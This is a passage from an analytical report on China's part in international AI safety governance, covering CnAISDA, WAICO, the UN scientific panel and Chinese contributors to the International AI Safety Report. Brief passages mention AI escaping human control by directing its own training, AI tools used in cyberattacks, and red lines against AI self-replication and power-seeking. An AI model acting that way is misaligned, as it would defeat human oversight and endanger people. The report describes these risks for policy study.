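Some of these experts already knew their foreign counterparts well. The Tsinghua University centre that Fu leads began a dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2019. The two institutions had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Chinese and Western scientists signed an open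 letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action on AI safety. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, helps convene the dialogue series that produced the letter.

### Competing for the role in 2024

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. For the next seven months there was no sign that China would follow. Then, in June 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, held a panel on AI safety at its annual conference. After comments from Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute.

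Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a national institute in July. That month, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Yao said people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and would be eliminated if they did nothing about it.

The Communist Party's leadership also met that July, for the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social goals for the next five years. It adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", so the leaders may not have had catastrophic risks in mind. But a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing about the goal in the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Many observers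 took the decision as a hint that China would soon have an AI safety institute, and expected the institute to test frontier models.

Several groups wanted to be China's AI safety institute. Shanghai launched its own institute in July, Beijing followed with Beijing-AISI in September, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who came to lead Beijing-AISI, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of a safety institute.

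That is the literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses. DigiChina found that the Internet Archive first saved a different website under the same Chinese name that September, five months before the launch. The site listed no people or organisations. In late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing observed that the government had still not announced a counterpart.

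No single candidate could do everything the British institute did. In October 2024 IAPS recommended partnering with CAICT on evaluations, TC260 on standards, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and BAAI on international cooperation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory on research and cooperation. All except TC260 ended up in CnAISDA, though Tsinghua's institute was included through its university. Singer and colleagues think the government preferred a coalition because that way it did not have to pick a winner.

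The two city institutes did not become members. However, Zeng, who directs Beijing-AISI, is listed as an expert on CnAISDA's website, and his research institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a member.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. The summit's official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another CnAISDA member.

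The founders shared a six-point initiative there. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for discussing AI governance, with safety institutes around the world actively discussing common risks and sharing good practice. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The governments that signed the main Paris statement that week, including China's, did not mention such dangers in it.

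The founders also proposed that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Fu, who became the association's main public voice, did not seem to think this meant keeping models closed. In an article in the South China Morning Post the next day, she accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their problems more easily. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report and has warned about releasing increasingly powerful models openly. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so her argument also suited their business. The initiative did not define a dangerous model, so it was compatible with both Fu's view and Bengio's.

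### A network centred on Tsinghua

The eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising choice because it had done little work on AI. It provides support services for more than 20 industry bodies, so it may do the same for CnAISDA. It might also have been included to represent economic development among members who care more about safety.

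Tsinghua is central to CnAISDA. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and Yao, Xue and Fu are based there. Singer and colleagues thought these figures could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA set one up. At the launch, CnAISDA's website listed ten experts without giving them roles and did not mention Fu. CnAISDA had not announced a director.

The Chinese name uses the word for "network" (wangluo) where the English has "association", and it puts development before safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network, and ordered the words differently to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese word for safety, anquan, also means security, which gives members some freedom over what they work on.

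CnAISDA's tie to the government has become a little clearer since its launch. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues guessed that its backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. A month later Huo Fupeng, who runs one of the commission's centres, said publicly that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". His statement fits the guess but doesn't prove it, and foreign institutes still can't tell from it whether anyone in government must listen to CnAISDA's advice.

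| Body | Built from | Examples of its work | Place in the International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A new government organisation | Tests frontier models, including before release | Member and coordinator |
| Canada's institute | Several existing organisations | Advice on how much of a test to publish | Member |
| France's institute | Several existing organisations | Advice on testing with little money | Member |
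| CnAISDA | Eight existing institutions | Meetings with foreign experts, while members do the testing | Not a member |

A coalition of existing bodies is therefore a normal design for a safety institute. CnAISDA differs more from the UK institute in resources. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, while they give the UK institute a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CSIS reported that the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in 2024, so the higher figure probably reflects later hiring.

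CnAISDA's stated concerns are closer to those of the original British institute than to those of the French one. France and India did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025. CnAISDA's founders included catastrophic risk in their first document the following month.

### What it has done since

Singer and colleagues named the July 2025 Shanghai conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously China's top leaders took frontier risks there and whether concrete commitments followed.

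CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary session on development and safety on the first day. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and hosted its own forum at the conference, reported in its newsletter, *Special Edition* (2025), that this was the first time a main session of the conference had focused explicitly on safety. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia considered his warning significant because CAICT evaluates models and advises on policy. The most specific outcome was a slightly revised set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies.

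The leaders' part of the test produced less. Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but his message was very similar to the one he had given a year earlier. Later that year, Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

CnAISDA met foreign experts in Shanghai again on 18 July 2026, this time behind closed doors. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) gives the organisers' account of the meeting. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks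 and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He listed the main risks as misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and damage to people's ability to think. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for grading safety capability, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

These subjects are close to the International Network's own work on common methods. But the organisers reported no agreement, and a member of a national delegation does not necessarily represent a safety institute. There is no public evidence that CnAISDA has tested a model jointly with a foreign institute.

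The association's members have had more practical foreign contact on their own than through the association. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Britain's institute also met Beijing-AISI, which is not a member. Such work has since become harder for Americans, because in March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of technology to listed organisations. American scientists may still talk to BAAI, but it is unclear when a technical conversation counts as a transfer, and this discourages both.

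CnAISDA does not seem to have gained a secretariat or staff of its own. In late 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest still found no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. In their account of the July 2026 meeting, the organisers listed the same eight members as at the launch and mentioned no staff or secretariat.

CnAISDA has gained little visible role inside China either. It was CAICT that invited Chinese companies to register for the 2026 round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI. Regulators rely on TC260, the standards committee outside CnAISDA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, and that China's AI regulator raised the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology the same month. Officials are paying more attention to the dangers CnAISDA's founders warned about, but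 through other channels.

### Whether it does more than represent China abroad

The sceptical view is that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China at international meetings. Its founders launched it in Paris with a website in English but not Chinese, and it does no testing. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mostly to take part in global discussions, although they believe the experts involved are genuinely worried about AI safety. It also has no staff, which Chinese leaders would presumably have provided if they wanted it to supervise the country's developers.

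Chinese official thinking gives the sceptics some support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a split between officials and researchers. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still meant controlling information, and that few people in the AI companies thought much about losing control of a model. This was in July 2026, before the regulator's September warning, so official attitudes may be changing.

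Paul Triolo, another fellow at the institute, argues that China was building a network of specialised institutes while foreigners mistakenly looked for a single one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the testing tools and has the advantage of training large models itself. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Zeng's in Beijing work on which risks to test for and what standards should apply. On this view, CnAISDA has no staff of its own because its member institutions already have enough.

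Triolo responds well to the complaint that CnAISDA does not test models, but he does not settle whether it has authority over developers, as he partly concedes. He found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also builds models that compete with theirs. Britain's institute depends on developers' consent too, but leading companies promised at Bletchley to support outside testing, and the institute has published results that embarrassed them. A network of good laboratories could keep finding dangers in Chinese models without being able to delay a release.

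There is some evidence that the group around CnAISDA has influence with China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have helped shape this language. But the scientist who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Three months later Zheng warned that AI might pass beyond human control once it directed its own training. Concern about losing control of AI seems to extend beyond CnAISDA's circle, which makes it harder to credit CnAISDA for the Party's language.

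CnAISDA's role as China's representative is not secure either. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework* predicted that the intergovernmental organisation China had proposed that summer, now called WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the main vehicle for China's work on AI safety. Another Chinese body with overlapping aims, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, had opened on the first day of the July 2025 conference. It was to work on policy coordination and widely accepted global frameworks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

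The prediction has been only half right so far. China's leaders have put far more diplomatic effort into WAICO than into CnAISDA, but WAICO concentrates on helping developing countries build and use AI, and CnAISDA was still meeting foreign safety experts in July 2026. A London institute that wanted to discuss testing methods would get more from Yao's team than from WAICO, a new organisation for training and infrastructure.

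### Whether inclusion or exclusion produced it

Singer and colleagues favour the view that including China spread the idea of safety institutes. They trace CnAISDA's international origins to Bletchley Park, where China's delegation, including academics and the vice-minister, met governments that were setting up the first institutes. In the launch document, CnAISDA's founders described such institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards, largely the same jobs that Britain had outlined for its own institute in 2023. Singer and colleagues think ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take a different form in each, and they see this as an alternative to treaties.

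The weakness of this account is that Britain and the United States announced their institutes publicly, so nobody needed to attend the summit to hear about them. Fu, Yao and Xue also had foreign contacts, some dating from years before the summit. The invitation probably made safety a more respectable subject for Chinese officials, which may have helped the founders win government support. A founder's testimony that the summit changed his or her plans would help show that the summit itself mattered, but no founder seems to have given any.

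The case for exclusion starts in July 2024, when Yao and Zhang argued for a national institute so that China could join the growing network. CnAISDA appeared less than three months after the Network first met without China, and its website said it would represent China in work with similar institutes abroad. Since CnAISDA had no staff and no testing role, its most plausible purpose was to get China into international discussions.

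The dates limit how much China's exclusion from the Network can explain CnAISDA's creation. The BAAI panel and Zeng's first network came in June 2024, after governments agreed in Seoul to link their institutes but before anyone had published a list of members. Zeng's United Nations slide also predates the San Francisco meeting. The prospect of a network may therefore have encouraged the project, but the meeting could at most have sped it up. Exclusion may even have slowed the project, if officials did fear founding an institute and then not being invited. Exclusion was clearly not necessary for a country to want an institute, since France, which was already in the Network, announced its own in January 2025, shortly before CnAISDA's launch.

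The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Contact with foreigners, at Bletchley and well before it, gave Chinese experts the idea and much of the vocabulary. The Network gave them an argument to use with officials and probably influenced the association's form, since a country that wanted a seat abroad needed a representative before it needed a laboratory. The word "counterpart" is fair if it means a partner for the other institutes. Calling CnAISDA a rival to the Network would be misleading, because its founders asked the world's institutes to work together and invited foreigners to both of their Shanghai conferences.

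## China's own forums: the Shanghai conference, WAICO and the United Nations

CnAISDA gives foreign safety experts a contact in China, but for dealings between governments, China says it prefers forums that any state can join. Xi Jinping announced this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China called for developing countries to have more say, objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international AI body.

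Chinese officials still use much the same terms. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and rejected closed and exclusive ways of developing it, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). This preference also suits China's interests, because most UN members are developing countries that want access to technology, and China can expect a friendlier majority there than among the ten members of the Network.

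### WAICO: from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when he opened WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

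Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO is based in Shanghai and deals only with civilian AI. It aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and address risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand among members, training people, aligning rules and technical standards, and building up open-source AI.

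WAICO has two organs, a council and a secretariat. The council tries to decide by consensus, and if it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 26 must be present, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. Any state can apply to join, and the council approves applications. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council agrees.

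China has one vote, like every other member, but it has other advantages. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, pointed out in the newspaper Kommersant that the agreement sets no limit on how much one donor can give and requires no public register of donations. The agreement also creates no permanent body of independent scientists. A rich host could easily become the main source of both money and expertise.

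Severe risks are a small part of WAICO's remit. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves testing models, reporting dangerous incidents or limiting what developers build. The ban on military work also excludes some of the subjects that worry governments most. WAICO could still address safety through its work on standards, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. Iran, a member, has already asked for something close to this. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran suggested a department for AI ethics at a meeting in Beijing, which the article calls WAICO's first summit.

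The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, but it is unclear whether it has done so. China was the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November 2026, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. If only three countries had ratified, two would make a quorum.

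### Who joined and who stayed away

Five more countries signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August Wang Yi was referring to 38 founding states. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed | China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Serbia, Iran, Vietnam and others |
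| Chose observer status | Bangladesh |
| Considering an invitation | Singapore |
| Did not sign | All G7 and EU states, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates |

Kenya is the only member of the Network that has clearly signed, which shows that a country can belong to both the Network and WAICO. Singapore would be the second. Serbia is the closest to a Western signatory, and the Hungarian site Ludovika found its presence unsurprising because China has invested heavily there. No Western government has publicly taken observer status.

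India's absence from WAICO is the most awkward for Beijing, because it weakens China's claim to speak for developing countries. Sytnik notes that India wants to represent them itself, as it did by hosting the New Delhi summit. Seven of the 11 BRICS members signed the WAICO agreement, but when BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference and did not mention WAICO.

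*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that several experts at a July meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a dialogue involving the Brookings Institution, called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part. That looks wrong, because MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted ten African states among the first 29 signatories.

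Before the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that China would welcome the United States as a member of WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Washington has focused on Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries also joining the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the group. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so it would be an early test of the warning.

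### Shanghai in July 2026

Xi opened WAIC the day after the signing with his first keynote at the conference. He said that people must always keep AI under their control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an evident reference to American limits on technology sales. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). The training offer is modest, averaging 1,000 places a year for most of the world's countries.

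Representatives of more than 100 countries attended. Published accounts are vague about official visitors from the United States and Europe and name no minister from either. The Americans and Europeans they mention include think-tank researchers, AI safety specialists and a representative of the German carmaker BMW. Some members of national delegations joined CnAISDA's closed meeting.

Shanghai was therefore roughly the reverse of the Network's San Francisco meeting, which some Chinese experts attended without their government. The difference is that China has asked the United States to join WAICO.

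Graylin and colleagues report that Alvin Graylin, one of the unofficial visitors, heard several Chinese contacts raise, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. At another session, participants discussed a shared vocabulary for AI incidents. They cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries. But Graylin's contacts doubted that Washington would keep its side of any deal, and a visiting researcher could not reassure them.

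Graylin argues that Western governments should engage with WAICO because a boycott would leave China to organise AI assistance for developing countries alone. He suggests observer status or technical work on evaluation standards. The counterargument is that WAICO makes Chinese standard-setting look multilateral, and that Western participation would strengthen that impression. British critics made a similar argument about prestige when Sunak invited China to Bletchley Park.

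The United States has probably lost little so far by staying out of WAICO, because the organization has published no standards. That could change quickly if its members adopted common technical rules. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to influence how countries use AI.

The American absence also hurts China. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel. WAICO could therefore train officials in dozens of countries without affecting most frontier AI development.

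### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The General Assembly set the terms for two UN bodies in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These bodies are closer than WAICO to what China asked for in 2023, since every UN member can attend the dialogue.

Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 members from all the UN's regions. In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

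The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This supports the suspicion that the summits lost their safety content partly because they grew. It also means China can put development first at the UN without having to persuade many people.

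The United States has been wary of both bodies. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, which China and most other countries supported. It took part in Geneva only at working level, where Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Still, both governments belong to the UN and can take part there without either having to join the other's forum.

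That same week in Geneva, the Chinese think tank CAICT launched an initiative at a neighbouring summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The initiative asked organisations around the world to pool their testing skills and resources, which is closer to the Network's work than anything in the WAICO agreement.

The UN bodies have not yet produced any rules, and Magliveras thinks they cannot lead to binding ones. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. The experts at the July forum had mixed but fairly positive views of the Geneva meeting. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

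### Did exclusion produce these forums?

A common argument for including China is that it will otherwise build rival institutions. Sytnik makes a version of this argument, describing WAICO as a response to Western formats that work as closed clubs and increase pressure on China.

The dates rule out the simplest form of the argument, that China began building its own forums because it was excluded. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative seven months before the leaders in Seoul agreed to link their institutes, and China had an invitation to Bletchley Park at the time. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. He was a guest at the conference and had reason to be polite, but WAICO and the initiative do share a concern with access and development.

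China's exclusion from technology explains WAICO better than its exclusion from safety bodies does. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, traces Beijing's attachment to open technology to the American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018. Xi's complaint in Shanghai was about national security restrictions, and much of WAICO's work concerns supply, skills and open-source AI. If China had mainly wanted a substitute for the Network, it would presumably have given WAICO a role in testing models. China would probably have proposed WAICO even if it had been invited to join the Network, because joining would not have eased chip controls.

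China has also pursued its own institutions while taking part in existing ones. It signed the Paris statement in February 2025 and proposed WAICO five months later. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement five months later. It had also founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while it was a member of the World Bank. Supporters of inclusion can reply that a summit invitation is a poor substitute for a permanent seat, and that China had less say in the World Bank than it wanted. But China also has its own ambitions, and Sytnik herself describes WAICO as a continuation of its long effort to promote Chinese standards abroad.

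The withdrawal of the United States may explain WAICO's timing as well as China's exclusion does, because it left China with less competition for the role of host. Li proposed WAICO after Washington had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, and Xi promoted it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

Exclusion does help explain why other countries signed. Gina Raimondo had wanted the Network to start with like-minded democracies, while WAICO sets no political conditions, and nearly all its founders were outside the Network. But Kenya signed although it belonged to the Network, and Kazakhstan signed although it had joined Pax Silica, so some governments seem to have wanted what both sides offered.

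Exclusion from the Network probably explains CAICT's call to pool testing skills, the smallest of the Chinese projects, better than it explains the others. As a Network member, CAICT could have shared its methods with foreign evaluators there. Nobody at CAICT has publicly given exclusion as the reason, and it may instead have wanted more users for its own tests.

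## Chinese scientists and the International AI Safety Report

China's scientists have often gone further in working with foreigners on AI safety than their government has. Their most formal role is in the International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research on what advanced AI can do, how it could cause harm and how to reduce the danger. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

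### Who writes the report and who advises

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report after the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers, and governments choose only the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley Park could nominate one person to the panel, as could the United Nations, the European Union and, later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

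The UK government published the procedures in February 2024. The panel meets at least twice during the work on each report, comments on drafts and sees a nearly final version. Bengio tries to reach agreement among the members, but he makes the final decision on the text, so no government can block a sentence through its nominee. A member who still disagrees can ask him to print the objection in a footnote or appendix.

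Britain took some of its guiding principles for the report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the UK government. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown afterwards. Governments do not approve any part of Bengio's report. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and it makes no policy recommendations. A government backs the report mainly by nominating a panel member and letting Bengio list its name.

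Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run the report's secretariat with colleagues from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Britain has agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025). The AI Security Institute therefore collects a Chinese nominee's comments on drafts while also coordinating the Network, which has no Chinese member.

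### The Chinese participants

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists four people from mainland Chinese institutions among the 75 experts who worked on it. The same four are among the 96 experts for the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

| Participant | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
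| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China's nominee on the panel | China's nominee on the panel | China nominated a panel member, whom the report does not name |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Writing group | Writing group | Writing group |
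| Zhipu AI | None | Industry reviewer | None |

Of the four, the Chinese government nominated only Zeng, and Bengio chose Yao, Zhang and Ng. Zeng was still China's nominee in July 2025, according to the membership notice in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, so he may well have stayed on for the third edition. Ng helped write the text, while the other three gave advice and feedback.

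Two researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology also worked on the interim edition. Leila Khalatbari belonged to the writing group, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser until she took a job at Meta. Both names appear again in the January 2025 edition, but neither appears in the 2026 edition.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to comment on the next one. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the 14 companies that reviewed the January 2025 edition. The third edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), thanks 18 companies, none of them Chinese. It therefore has no recorded comment from the companies that build China's models, even though it includes a section on open-weight models, which Chinese companies dominate. It is unclear whether Zhipu declined to review the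 2026 edition or was not asked.

### The United States drops out and China stays

The governments of 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated panel members for the first two editions of the report. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, but by July 2025 Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department, had replaced him. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 update, still gave the number of countries as 30.

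Three months later the number was 29, according to the third edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The names in it match the 2025 list except that the United States is missing. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer questions about the decision. The officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have wanted fewer international commitments, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

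China, by contrast, has had a nominee listed in all three editions. This is a modest achievement, because nominating a professor takes little effort and does not commit the government to anything in the text. But many critics of China's invitation to Bletchley expected it to be the unreliable party, and it was the United States, where most frontier models are built, that withdrew.

American scientists at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley helped to write the 2026 edition even though their government had withdrawn. Bengio had recruited them himself, so they did not need the government's approval to stay.

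### Did Chinese participation change the text?

The International AI Safety Report contains almost no recorded dissent. The interim edition has an appendix for differing views, and the only panel member in it is Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who thought the tone was too negative and wanted the next edition to say more about effects on society and human rights. Neither later edition has such an appendix, though members could also have put objections in footnotes.

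Zeng may have stayed silent in the interim edition because he agreed with the text, because Bengio had accepted his changes during drafting, or because he disagreed but preferred not to say so in print. The first explanation is quite plausible, since Zeng, who came to lead Beijing-AISI, has long worried about the same risks as Bengio.

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report cites Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen models alongside those of the leading American developers. In a note added to the January 2025 edition after the writing had ended, Bengio used DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of how researchers were making advanced reasoning cheaper. These references are weak evidence of Chinese influence on the report, because anyone reviewing the field would have come across the same work.

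The contents of the 2026 edition suggest that Beijing was not steering the text. China's diplomats have pressed for years for wider access to AI. The interim edition had a section on the "global AI divide", on which Bengio promised more, and the January 2025 edition had a section on the divide in research and development. The 2026 edition has no such section, although China was still taking part and the United States was not. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel. *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (IISD, 2026) reports that Guterres proposed two experts from China and two from the United States for that panel, so China had another place to raise the subject.

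The change in how the report treats open-weight models is harder to interpret. The January 2025 edition discussed them in the chapter on risks, and the 2026 edition moved them to the chapter on managing risks. Chinese developers would probably prefer the new placement, but so would Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which both reviewed the two editions. The move may also have been meant only to make the structure tidier.

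Chinese participation might instead have made the International AI Safety Report more cautious about criticising China. Its list of key developments says that "state-associated groups" have used AI in cyberattacks, without naming a country. In an interview about the report, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio discussed the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks in late 2025, which the interviewer said were allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The difference may reflect caution, but a short list of findings would often leave out such a detail anyway.

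The published material does not show how much Chinese participants influenced the report. The secretariat does not appear to have released the drafts or the panel's comments, so outsiders cannot see what Zeng asked for, whether officials in Beijing gave him instructions, or which suggestions from Yao and Zhang the writers accepted. The drafts from before and after the panel's comments would be the clearest evidence. Without them, the safest reading is that Chinese participants made up about one expert in 20, served mostly as advisers, and had no visible effect on the conclusions.

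### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The report describes the evidence but makes no recommendations. Some of the same scientists have made recommendations through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that end in a public statement. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Its open letter called for governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

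In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan agreed on five red lines. They wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
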